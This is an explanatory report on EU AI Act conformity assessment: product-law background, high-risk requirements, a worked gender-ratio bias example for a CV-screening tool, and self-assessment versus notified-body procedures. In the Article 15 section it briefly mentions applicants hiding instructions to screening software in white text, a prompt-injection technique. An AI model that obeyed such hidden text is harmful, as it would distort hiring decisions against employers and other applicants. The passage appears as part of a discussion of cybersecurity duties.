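# Independent assessments and guardrails in European AI regulation

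## Conformity assessment, CE marking and the meaning of "guardrails"

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans nine practices, places duties on the developers of general-purpose models (the large models behind chatbots and many other products) and imposes few requirements on most other AI systems. It permits "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, but under stricter rules than most. From December 2027, a company may sell a high-risk system in the EU only after a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a product meets the legal requirements for sale. Most developers may carry out the assessment themselves, while some must go to an outside organisation. People disagree about how much harm either kind of check will prevent, and direct evidence is scarce because the high-risk rules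 do not yet apply.

Conformity assessment is much older than the AI Act. The EU already uses it for toys, machinery and medical equipment, and the Act is hard to follow without some idea of how it works for those products.

### How the EU controls product safety

EU product law divides the work among several parties. Legislators write the essential requirements, which state in general terms what a product must achieve for health and safety. Standards bodies supply the technical detail. The manufacturer shows that its product complies, with or without outside help, and public authorities check products already on the market. The European Commission explains this system in *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022). The guide is not legally binding, but the accountancy body ICAEW, in *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), calls it key to interpreting the rules.

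Harmonised standards contain much of the detail. A European standards body writes them at the Commission's request, and the EU then cites them in its Official Journal. The British government guidance *Using harmonised standards for placing CE marked products in Great Britain* (2025) explains that manufacturers can use a standard to demonstrate compliance with EU law once it has been cited. Authorities presume that a product that follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers, which is known legally as "presumption of conformity". The European Union's guide for businesses, *Conformity assessment*, says that a manufacturer may choose another technical solution but then has to explain in more detail how the product meets the law.

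Manufacturers may assess many products themselves. For others, typically the riskier ones, the law requires a notified body, which the European Union's *CE marking* guide describes as an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products. Notified bodies are usually private. Even when one takes part, the manufacturer keeps the main responsibility. The European Commission's *Manufacturers* page lists the manufacturer's duties as the conformity assessment, the technical documentation on which the assessment is based, a signed declaration of conformity and the CE marking.

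The European Commission's brochure for businesses, *CE marking makes Europe's market yours!*, explains that a manufacturer who puts the CE mark on a product declares on its own responsibility that the product complies. No central EU body grants the mark, though it is easily mistaken for an official seal of approval.

The controls described so far are ex ante, meaning they apply before sale, while ex post controls apply afterwards. Market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that police products on the market, may demand the technical documentation, examine the product and order the manufacturer to correct or withdraw it. The two kinds of control depend on each other, since an authority that opens a case years later starts from the file the manufacturer compiled before the sale. In *Towards the EU Product Act* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC writes that a surge of goods from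 outside the EU, especially through online marketplaces, has put more unsafe and non-compliant products into circulation. It wants a planned European Product Act to update market surveillance.

### How the AI Act took over the model

In its February 2020 White Paper on artificial intelligence, the European Commission described the difficulties of applying product safety law to AI. General safety law applied to products but not to services, and outside a few sectors it was unclear whether it covered stand-alone software. It also focused on risks present at the time of sale, although updates or further machine learning can change a system long afterwards.

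The Commission nevertheless proposed to extend the product model to AI. High-risk applications would undergo an "objective, prior conformity assessment", which could include testing, inspection or certification, and checks of the algorithms and the data used in development. A system that failed because of its training data might need retraining. But the Commission thought some requirements, such as the duty to inform users, were poorly suited to a check before sale, and it expected that systems that learn in use might need repeated assessments. Authorities would therefore keep monitoring systems after sale and, where appropriate, test them.

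The White Paper leaned towards outside assessors. Member states could entrust the assessments to notified bodies, and testing centres would make independent audits possible. The Commission expected these audits to increase trust and ensure objectivity. The final law, the AI Act, relies much less on outside assessors. Among the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can currently require a notified body.

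The Commission proposed the Act in 2021. According to European Sources Online, a database of EU documents, the Council, which represents the member states, settled its position in December 2022, the European Parliament settled its own in June 2023, and the two reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023. They signed the Act on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August. During this process, they added a chapter on general-purpose models. The preamble, in the text from the Council of the European Union (2024), first states the aim of improving the functioning of the internal market, along with promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI. A single set of checks is supposed to both let a company sell across the EU and protect the public.

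The AI Act adapts the vocabulary of product law. It replaces the manufacturer with the provider, the company or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer with a hiring tool. When a provider assesses its own system without a notified body, the procedure is called internal control.

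Other requirements address the worry that AI changes over time. A provider of a high-risk system needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing, monitoring and correcting its products. It must also carry out post-market monitoring by collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after sale. National market surveillance authorities supervise most high-risk systems. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models and some of the systems built on them, chiefly where the same company makes both.

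### Two routes to high-risk status

The Commission's White Paper proposed a general test, under which an application would be high-risk if both its sector and its particular use carried significant risks. Hospital appointment scheduling would not normally qualify, although healthcare is a risky sector. Recruitment tools would always qualify. The final law relies on lists instead, and *Article 6*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out two ways a system can qualify as high-risk.

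One way for an AI system to be classed as high-risk is to meet two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by the existing product laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and those laws must require a third-party assessment of the product. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives the example of an AI safety component in robot-assisted surgery.

The other route depends on what the system is for. Annex III lists sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment, credit and biometrics. The European Commission gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. Such software mostly risks harming fundamental rights, above all the right not to suffer discrimination. Product-safety methods have a much shorter history with these harms than with physical injury.

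A system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which a tool that scores individual applicants would usually do. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before sale, register the system in an EU database and show the reasoning to authorities on request.

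The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* makes clear that classification depends on the purpose the provider specifies. The provider is therefore the first to judge whether its own system is high-risk, before any conformity assessment begins, and if it wrongly concludes that the system is not, it will skip the assessment. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with worked examples by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that deadline, and its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft during a public consultation that ran until 23 July.

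In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the product route. A component that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The regulation also removed machinery from the AI Act's direct application, and the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

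### Two meanings of "guardrail"

Politicians and engineers mean different things by "guardrails" for AI. In policy, a guardrail is a rule meant to keep AI development within safe limits. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen (2023) used the word in this sense in her *2023 State of the Union Address*, when she told the European Parliament that a global framework for AI should rest on "guardrails, governance and guiding innovation". She counted the AI Act, a statute that applies to companies, as a guardrail.

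In engineering, a guardrail is a technical measure applied to a system to block harmful behaviour or output. EU law now uses the term in this sense too. Recital 12, in the explanatory preamble of the Digital Omnibus, lists "runtime prompt guardrails" among possible safeguards. These are filters that check each user's request, or prompt, while the system is in use and block those that ask for forbidden material. The list also includes cleaning the data before training, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its output, and looking for patterns of abuse among users.

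The recital explains a ban and does not directly concern high-risk systems. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider whose system could foreseeably produce such material may sell it only with "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The ban involves no conformity assessment, but the recital explains unusually plainly what the law requires of a technical guardrail. The safeguards have to match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the harm or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways, so merely installing a filter is not enough.

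A conformity assessment is supposed to connect the two kinds of guardrail for high-risk systems. The statute sets a requirement, the provider chooses technical and organisational safeguards to meet it, and the assessment checks before sale whether those safeguards exist and work. A system that fails may not legally go on the market.

The AI Act requires human oversight of software that screens applications for social security benefits. One way to provide it, which the European Commission described in the White Paper, is to give a rejection no effect until a person has reviewed and approved it. An assessor can confirm fairly easily, from the technical documentation and a demonstration, that the software holds rejections back. Establishing that the review protects applicants is much harder. It doesn't protect them if caseworkers approve every suggestion within seconds, and whether they do so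 depends partly on staffing and training at an agency that the provider does not run. The Commission recognised this problem in 2020, when it wrote that developers may have limited ability to control risks once a system is in use.

How much an assessment shows about a safeguard depends largely on whether the assessor tests it or only reads about it, and on how closely the test conditions resemble later use.

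### When the rules apply

The German occupational safety body KAN set out the Act's original timetable in *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024). The Act would generally apply from 2 August 2026, and the rules for AI in regulated products would follow a year later. The Digital Omnibus, dated 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of those duties would have begun.

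| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the first eight prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on notified bodies, general-purpose models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions, apart from the high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex III |
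| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex I |

The legislators' two main reasons for the delay were that the technical standards and the national authorities were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. When they missed that deadline, the Commission extended it to August 2025, and they missed that as well. One standard, on quality management systems, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

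Providers can comply without harmonised standards, but they lose the presumption of conformity and have to work out for themselves what terms like "appropriate accuracy" mean. The Commission can also adopt "common specifications" as a fallback. In October 2026 it proposed clearer rules for using them, as part of a plan to cut the average time for writing a European standard from six years to four, according to *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

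Many systems will escape assessment for a while even after the new dates. The Act's high-risk duties do not apply to systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly, and the Digital Omnibus makes clear that this exemption covers a whole type and model. A provider that lawfully sells the first copy of a CV-sorting tool in November 2027 may therefore keep selling the same tool to private employers for years without an assessment. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but has no end date for other systems. Because companies update software frequently, how long it lasts in practice will depend largely on which updates authorities treat as significant.

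## What a developer must prove before a high-risk system is sold

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set the requirements for high-risk systems. Before selling a system, the provider must compile evidence that the system meets these requirements, and Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system. These articles mostly specify what the provider must examine and write down. They set no pass mark, so the provider decides what is good enough, subject to correction by whoever checks the evidence.

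A hypothetical company sells software that reads CVs and shortlists applicants for employers, a high-risk use under Annex III.

### Risks and data (Articles 9 and 10)

Article 9 requires a risk management system, which is a process that the provider documents and repeats throughout the system's life. The provider identifies the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and chooses measures against them. It later adds any risks found through its post-market monitoring. The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, and then add controls for those it could not remove. It must also inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them. The provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable, but the Act does not define "acceptable".

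For the CV company, one foreseeable misuse is that an employer rejects everyone below a certain score without opening their applications. The company's evidence would be a register of such risks, with an estimate of each risk, a measure to reduce it and some reasoning. Article 9 targets harms that a developer could have foreseen but never looked for. It covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information, so it largely excludes risks caused by understaffing in an employer's personnel department.

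The article also requires providers to test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds they have defined in advance. They may not look at the results first and then choose thresholds that those results meet.

Article 10 covers the training set from which a model learns, the validation set the developer uses to tune it, and the testing set used for the final measurement. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider has to record where the data came from and how it labelled and cleaned them, look for biases likely to cause discrimination or other harm, and take measures against those it finds. If the CV company trained its model on ten years of decisions by employers who preferred men, the model would probably learn the same preference, and the company ought to notice this when it checks the data. The provider's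 evidence is a description of the datasets and their known gaps, together with the results of the bias checks. For systems that follow hand-written rules and have no training data, Article 10 applies only to the testing set.

To look for bias, a company has to know which applicants belong to which group. Sex is ordinary personal data under EU law, but ethnicity, religion and health are among the special categories that companies may generally not process. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the amending regulation, sets out an exception in a new Article 4a. A provider may process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system, provided that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must restrict access to the data, may not pass them on, and must delete them once it has corrected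 the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Deletion protects the applicants, but an assessor who arrives a year later may be unable to repeat the test on the same people and will depend on the company's account.

### Records and instructions (Articles 11 to 13)

Article 11 requires the provider to complete technical documentation before the sale and keep it up to date. This documentation allows someone outside the development team to check the company's claims. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept. The Digital Omnibus extended this option to "small mid-caps", the next size up.

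Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These logs should help people notice when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and they supply data for post-market monitoring. The CV company might log the software version, each applicant's score and whether a recruiter overruled it. It can largely choose what to log, because the Act sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Logging is meant to prevent harm that goes on for months because nobody can reconstruct what the system did. An assessor can run the system before the sale to see whether it produces useful logs, though none exist yet from real use.

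Article 13 requires that the deployer, here the employer, be able to interpret the software's output and use it appropriately. The provider gives instructions to the employer, but not to job applicants. These instructions state the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy and the metrics behind it, the circumstances known to create risks and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. They also explain how to oversee the system and read its logs. With good instructions, a hospital is less likely to use a tool to hire experienced nurses when the developer tested it only on graduate trainees.

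### Oversight and performance (Articles 14 and 15)

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider builds the necessary measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to take. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The aim is to prevent a wrong output from becoming a decision because no one examined it. The evidence is usually a description of the interface, the provider's assessment of which measures are needed, and the instructions.

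If recruiters see only the shortlist, they can remove a weak candidate but cannot restore a strong one the software rejected. The CV company could truthfully claim that a human makes every hiring decision, but the recruiters would not see most of the software's mistakes.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. A robust system keeps working properly despite errors and unusual inputs. A CV in two columns, for example, should get about the same score as the same CV in one. Cybersecurity means protection against attacks such as tampering with the training data or crafting inputs to fool the model. An applicant might try the latter by hiding instructions to the software in white text. The provider relies mainly on test reports as evidence, and must declare the accuracy levels in the instructions.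 A product that meets certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products, now counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirement.

The requirements may become lighter for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus allows the Commission to limit specific duties under Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where existing product law gives equivalent or higher protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to set out which systems and duties this affects, so manufacturers do not yet know exactly what they will have to prove.

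### The quality management system and the technical file

Article 17 requires a quality management system with written procedures. Among other things, these must set out how the company will comply with the Act, handle changes to its systems, control design, manage data and report serious incidents. They must also state when and how often it tests, and which managers and staff are responsible for what. The article addresses harms caused by disorganization in a company, such as when nobody tests an update or an employer's complaint never reaches the engineers. The evidence is the procedures and records that people followed them.

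The Digital Omnibus says the quality management system required by Article 17 should be proportionate to the size of the company, though every provider must maintain the rigour and level of protection needed for compliance. Meeting Article 17 does not prove that the product itself works as it should, since a company may follow all its procedures and still produce a hiring tool that shortlists too few women.

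Annex IV lists the contents of the technical file. It begins with a general description of the system, covering its purpose, version, user interface and instructions. A much longer part covers development, where the provider has to explain its main design choices, the assumptions behind them, the trade-offs it made, the data it used, how it tested the result and what the system optimises for. A responsible person must date and sign the test reports. The file also has to state the system's limitations, its expected accuracy overall and for particular groups, and any foreseeable unintended outcomes.

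The remaining parts are a justification of the performance metrics, a description of the risk management system, a record of changes, a list of the standards the provider applied, the declaration of conformity and a plan for post-market monitoring. If the provider did not apply harmonised standards, it must instead describe how it met the requirements.

Another company may hold some of this information. If the CV company built its tool on a language model bought from a supplier, it cannot describe the model's training data from its own knowledge. Article 25 therefore requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the CV company needs to comply. Suppliers who offer components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

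### A worked example: 300 men and 210 women

Suppose the invented company tests its tool on 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The tool shortlists 300 men (30%) and 210 women (21%). The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.70, so a woman is 70% as likely as a man to be shortlisted.

Nearly every article discussed so far applies to this result. The company has to investigate whether its data explain the gap and correct any bias (Article 10), and treat the gap as a risk to a fundamental right and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable (Article 9). It must also judge whether the tool's performance is appropriate (Article 15), record the figures for each group in the technical file and, where appropriate, give them to employers (Articles 11 and 13). Recruiters need a way to find the women the tool wrongly rejected (Article 14), and the logs should make it possible to recalculate the ratio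 in real use (Article 12).

The Act sets no number that would make 0.70 a pass or a fail. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act specifies neither an appropriate level of accuracy nor a way to determine one. The provider has to list its metrics, justify them for that system and state the expected results. In its request for standards, the Commission defined accuracy as the system's capability to perform the task its developer designed it for. This is broader than the statistic of the same name, which is the share of predictions that are correct.

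Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices behind any such evaluation: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and where to set the threshold. Each involves a judgement about which errors matter, even though it looks technical. Their example is an app that claims to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". If two people in every thousand had melanoma, an app that told everyone they were healthy would be 99.8% accurate but miss every case. Accuracy gives a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight, which few patients would accept.

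The same four choices can reverse the CV company's result. Suppose experienced recruiters also read the 2,000 test applications and judged 400 of the men and 280 of the women qualified, and the tool shortlisted only people they considered qualified. The company could then report any of the following figures.

| Measure | Men | Women | Women's figure divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the tool shortlists | 30% | 21% | 0.70 |
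| Share of qualified applicants whom the tool shortlists | 75% | 75% | 1.00 |
| Share of decisions that match the recruiters' view | 90% | 93% | 1.03 |

The tool treats men and women exactly alike on the second measure, and does slightly better for women on the third, ordinary statistical accuracy. The company could reasonably defend the second measure if the recruiters judged fairly. If they underrated women, the measure would reproduce their mistake and still show a perfect score, so the choice of data matters here at least as much as the choice of formula.

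The measures also conflict. To raise the women's shortlisting rate to 30%, the tool would have to shortlist 300 women, at least 20 of whom the recruiters considered unqualified. Whether that is a drawback again depends on how much one trusts the recruiters.

A smaller test also makes the ratio less certain. With 1,000 people in each group, the usual 95% margin of error puts the true ratio between about 0.60 and 0.82. With 100 in each group and the same percentages, the range would be roughly 0.43 to 1.14, and the company could not rule out that the tool favours women. The company has to decide whether its limit applies to the measured ratio or to the bottom of the range. In a small test, using the measured ratio makes the result look much better than it should.

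Finally, the company must set the limit before the test and be able to justify it. A measured ratio of 0.70 fails under a limit of 0.80, which employment regulators in the United States use as a rule of thumb, but passes under a limit of 0.65. Two honest companies with identical software and identical results could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether they may sell it. An authority may later reject a company's justification, and EU equality law separately prohibits sex discrimination in recruitment, whatever the technical file contains.

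Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues worry that providers will rely on standard machine-learning benchmarks, which mainly compare models with one another, and give little thought to the people a particular use affects. The provider must at least justify its metrics in the file, so an assessor can see which ones it chose and ask how the system scored on others.

### What an assessor can test

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) sorts the Act's duties into eleven groups and matches them with methods of verifying them, which it divides into controls and tests. A control examines a procedure, document or organisational safeguard, while a test measures how the system behaves under specified conditions.

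All seven methods listed for human oversight are controls. For example, an assessor confirms that an operator can take over manually at any time, that the organisation has documented its oversight arrangements and that any tampering with the logs would be detectable. Five of the seven methods listed for robustness are tests, including stress tests, deliberate attacks by testers (red teaming) and a check on whether the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The other two are controls, which cover backup components and a way to hand over to a human when the system fails.

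Under this division, accuracy and robustness are largely testable. An assessor can also test for bias in the data or the output, as the CV example shows. Quality management and most of risk management fall under controls, because there the assessor examines how a company works.

The two categories overlap more than their labels suggest. Several of the robustness tests only check that someone else has tested the system. The assessor determines whether the system has been through extreme loads, or whether adversarial testing takes place, and could answer both from the provider's reports without touching the system. Human oversight, meanwhile, can be tested by experiment. The CV company could hide fifty strong applications among the rejections and count how many the recruiters recover. If they recovered only three, the company would have evidence that its recruiters miss most wrongly rejected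 candidates, which it could not learn from a description of the interface.

The list for human oversight contains no experiment of this kind, so a provider that followed the list as it stands would document its oversight in detail without finding out whether that oversight catches mistakes. Buscemi and colleagues present their mapping as a reference that others can extend, and the Act does not prevent a provider from going beyond the list.

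### A trial run with an emotion recognition system

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) tries self-certification on a working system: software that recognises emotions in faces, a use that Annex III lists as high-risk. The software is part of RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam records the viewer's face and the plot of a film changes with their apparent emotions.

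The researchers used the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. It is a detailed questionnaire covering six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each dimension, the assessor collects technical data and documents to argue that the system meets the criteria. In an earlier attempt, the software had failed several requirements. It relied on an open-source program that nobody maintained any longer, so the researchers could record the faults but not repair them. For the new trial, they rebuilt the model from scratch and matched its behaviour to the original's published description as closely as they could.

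Autischer and colleagues assessed two of the six dimensions, reliability and fairness. In a preliminary analysis, they had rated both as medium risk, along with other dimensions that they did not have time to assess.

The rebuilt model failed its first assessment because the datasets contained too little information about ethnicity, age and other characteristics to judge its fairness. The researchers switched to adapted datasets with the missing labels, which they created using a modified version of FairFace, a project for estimating such characteristics from photographs. The fairness result therefore depends partly on how good those estimates are. Technical tests then exposed further weaknesses in the documentation, the test procedures and the consistency of the model's performance. After repairs, the model was more accurate and reliable than the first version, and it met the catalogue's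 criteria on both dimensions.

The trial is good evidence that an assessment can improve a system when the developer does it during development and is willing to make changes. Autischer and colleagues found that much of the documentation emerged naturally along the way, and that testing revealed reliability problems that a document review alone could have missed. The trial is weaker evidence that self-assessment catches bad systems, because the people who graded the model had also rebuilt and repaired it, and they had no product to sell or launch date to meet.

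Passing the trial did not amount to legal compliance. Fraunhofer completed the catalogue before the Act was final, and a catalogue cannot replace harmonised standards, most of which did not exist. The trial also left four dimensions unexamined, so it missed much of what Articles 13 and 14 require, as well as the cybersecurity part of Article 15. A company that wants to sell such a biometric system cannot currently rely on self-assessment, because the Act allows it only where the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications.

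### Where the harmonised standards stand

The European Commission's question-and-answer page *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes* lists the ten areas in which the Commission has requested standards. They cover the subjects of Articles 9 to 15 except the technical file, with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate items, plus quality management and conformity assessment. The page also says that the burden of proof shifts when a provider follows a standard cited in the Official Journal, so an authority that doubts the system must show that it does not comply.

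One standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, has reached that point. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. The citation, which brings the presumption of conformity, came in a Commission decision on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of digital regulation. The European Parliament's briefing dates the standard itself to October, the month of the citation.

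The scope of the presumption is a little unclear. As worded on ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* applies it to the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems and to the duties for general-purpose models, but Article 17, on quality management, is in Section 3. The Digital Omnibus instructed the Commission to request standards that support a presumption for both sections, and CEN-CENELEC presents EN 18286 as a clearer route to showing conformity with Article 17. The legislators therefore seem to have assumed that the presumption covers Article 17, although the main provision does not mention it. Either way, the CV company could follow EN 18286 in full without gaining a presumption that its shortlists are fair.

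Companies cannot rely on a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, to meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system. The European Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions out of line with that requirement, so it asked for a new standard.

The other standards are late despite an effort to speed them up. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes measures from October 2025 intended to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. They included a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. In May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the logging part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) were still drafts, open for comment by national standards bodies. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and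 Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, also lists standards on transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and conformity assessment as under development.

Accuracy seems to be the least settled area. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected a shared standard on accuracy and robustness, numbered prEN 18229-2. The Portail Qualité sheet lists that number for transparency, and its selection of major projects includes no general European standard on accuracy, only one on evaluating computer vision. The work may well continue under another number. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect any eventual standard to explain how to select, measure and document metrics, but to let the provider decide what level is acceptable. The CV company would then have an official method for calculating its ratio, but would still have to justify the limit it set.

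## Who carries out the assessment and what each procedure checks

A company that sells CV-sorting software and one that sells face identification software must meet the same requirements, but only the second currently has to pass an outside assessment. Article 43 of the AI Act determines who carries out each conformity assessment, and the Digital Omnibus rewrote its part on regulated products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition of the amended Act, marks the old and new wording.

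### Which procedure applies

For seven of the eight areas of use listed in Annex III, including education, employment and law enforcement, the provider must use internal control. The CV company cannot opt for a notified body instead. It may hire an auditor for its own reassurance, but the auditor's report has no formal role in the procedure.

The legislators explained this choice in recital 125, which is reprinted in Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment*. They accepted that complex high-risk systems call for a suitable third-party procedure, but limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers' experience was in product safety, where the risks are different. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, after considering how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

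The eighth area, biometrics, covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories by their physical or behavioural traits, or infer their emotions. The European Commission's *Article 43*, part of its online edition of the Act, lets a provider that has applied harmonised standards or common specifications choose between internal control and a notified body. The provider must use a notified body if there are no such standards or specifications, or if it has applied only part of a standard or has not applied the common specifications. If the EU has cited a standard with a restriction, the provider needs the notified body only for the restricted part. If the missing standards appear before the duties begin in December 2027, providers that follow them may never need an outside assessor.

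For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, and the assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements. Some product laws let manufacturers do without a notified body if they apply harmonised standards. Manufacturers that add high-risk AI keep that option only if they have also applied standards or common specifications for all the requirements in the AI Act's Articles 9 to 15, which no toymaker could do today. When a system falls under both annexes, as a medical device that recognises patients' emotions might, the provider follows the product law.

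| System | Procedure | Must a notified body take part? |
|---|---|---|
| CV-screening tool | Internal control (Annex VI) | No |
| Face identification system | Annex VI or Annex VII, at the provider's choice, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise Annex VII | Yes, as long as the standards are missing. For police, immigration and asylum authorities and EU institutions, a public authority takes the notified body's place |
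| Medical AI that reads scans | The procedure in the Medical Devices Regulation, with the AI Act's requirements added | Yes for device classes IIa, IIb and III, which normally include diagnostic software |
| AI in machinery | The procedure in the Machinery Regulation; Article 43 no longer applies | Yes for safety functions that use "self-evolving" machine learning; otherwise it depends on the type of machine and the standards applied |

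When the European Union removed machinery from the AI Act's direct application, it placed the machinery rules on a second list, alongside those for cars and aircraft. The Commission has to carry the AI Act's requirements over into machinery law, along with the duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The online commentary *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated, not dropped, which is fair for the requirements. But the Commission's instructions do not include Article 43, so machinery law alone determines who carries out the assessment.

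Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, explain who carries out the assessment under machinery law. An outside assessor must check safety functions based on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". For a second group of machines, the manufacturer can avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards, and for the rest it assesses the machine itself. The phrase "self-evolving" may exclude a model that stops learning before the sale, which would leave much industrial AI to the manufacturer's own judgement.

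### Internal control, step by step

*Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* sets out three checks for the provider to carry out. The provider first verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. Finally, it verifies that its design and development process and its post-market monitoring arrangements match the documentation.

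At the CV company, a compliance manager might first check that there is a procedure for testing updates and someone responsible for it. She would then read the technical file and decide whether the evidence supports the company's claims, including its case for accepting a shortlisting ratio of 0.70 between women and men. Finally, she would compare the file with the engineers' records. If the file describes a bias test on version 2.1 and the company is about to sell version 2.3, she should delay the sale.

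Under Annex VI, the provider reviews its own reports of the tests it ran earlier under Article 9, and doesn't have to run new ones. The annex also allows people who built the system to review it, so in a small company the lead engineer may do the whole assessment. The provider sends the file to an authority only on request.

A provider that is satisfied with the result draws up the declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, and registers the system in the EU database. For online software, the CE marking can be a digital mark in the interface. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number must follow the CE marking. An employer can therefore tell that no notified body approved the CV tool if its CE marking has no number.

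Internal control produces no certificate that could expire. Jacobs and colleagues point out that under Annex VI the provider has to check its quality management system only once, whereas a notified body returns for scheduled audits. The Digital Omnibus kept this difference. Under internal control, an authority may still inspect the product, but no outside body does so on a schedule.

### Assessment by a notified body, step by step

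Suppose a second company sells software that compares the faces of people entering a football stadium with photographs of banned supporters. The company must follow the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*.

The company files two applications with a notified body of its choice. The first is for its quality management system and includes the written procedures, a list of the AI systems they cover and the technical documentation for each. The second is for the technical documentation of the particular product. In both, the company declares that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which stops it from applying to several at once and accepting the most favourable answer.

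The notified body first judges whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17 and gives reasons for its decision. If the company later wants to change its approved procedures or add another AI system to the list, it must tell the notified body, which decides whether a reassessment is needed.

The notified body then examines the technical file. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate, but only as far as its task requires. It can require the company to provide more evidence or run further tests. If it is not satisfied with the company's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

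A notified body that finds the company's test report convincing therefore does not have to run the software. The more readily notified bodies declare themselves dissatisfied with such reports, the further the procedure will go beyond an expert reading of the company's own evidence.

The notified body's right to see the data may also conflict with the rules on bias checks. The stadium company needs data on ethnicity to find out whether its software misidentifies some ethnic groups more often than others. Article 4a forbids the company to share that data, but Annex VII gives the notified body full access to the testing data. Neither provision settles which rule prevails, so the notified body may have to rely on the company's summary of the bias test.

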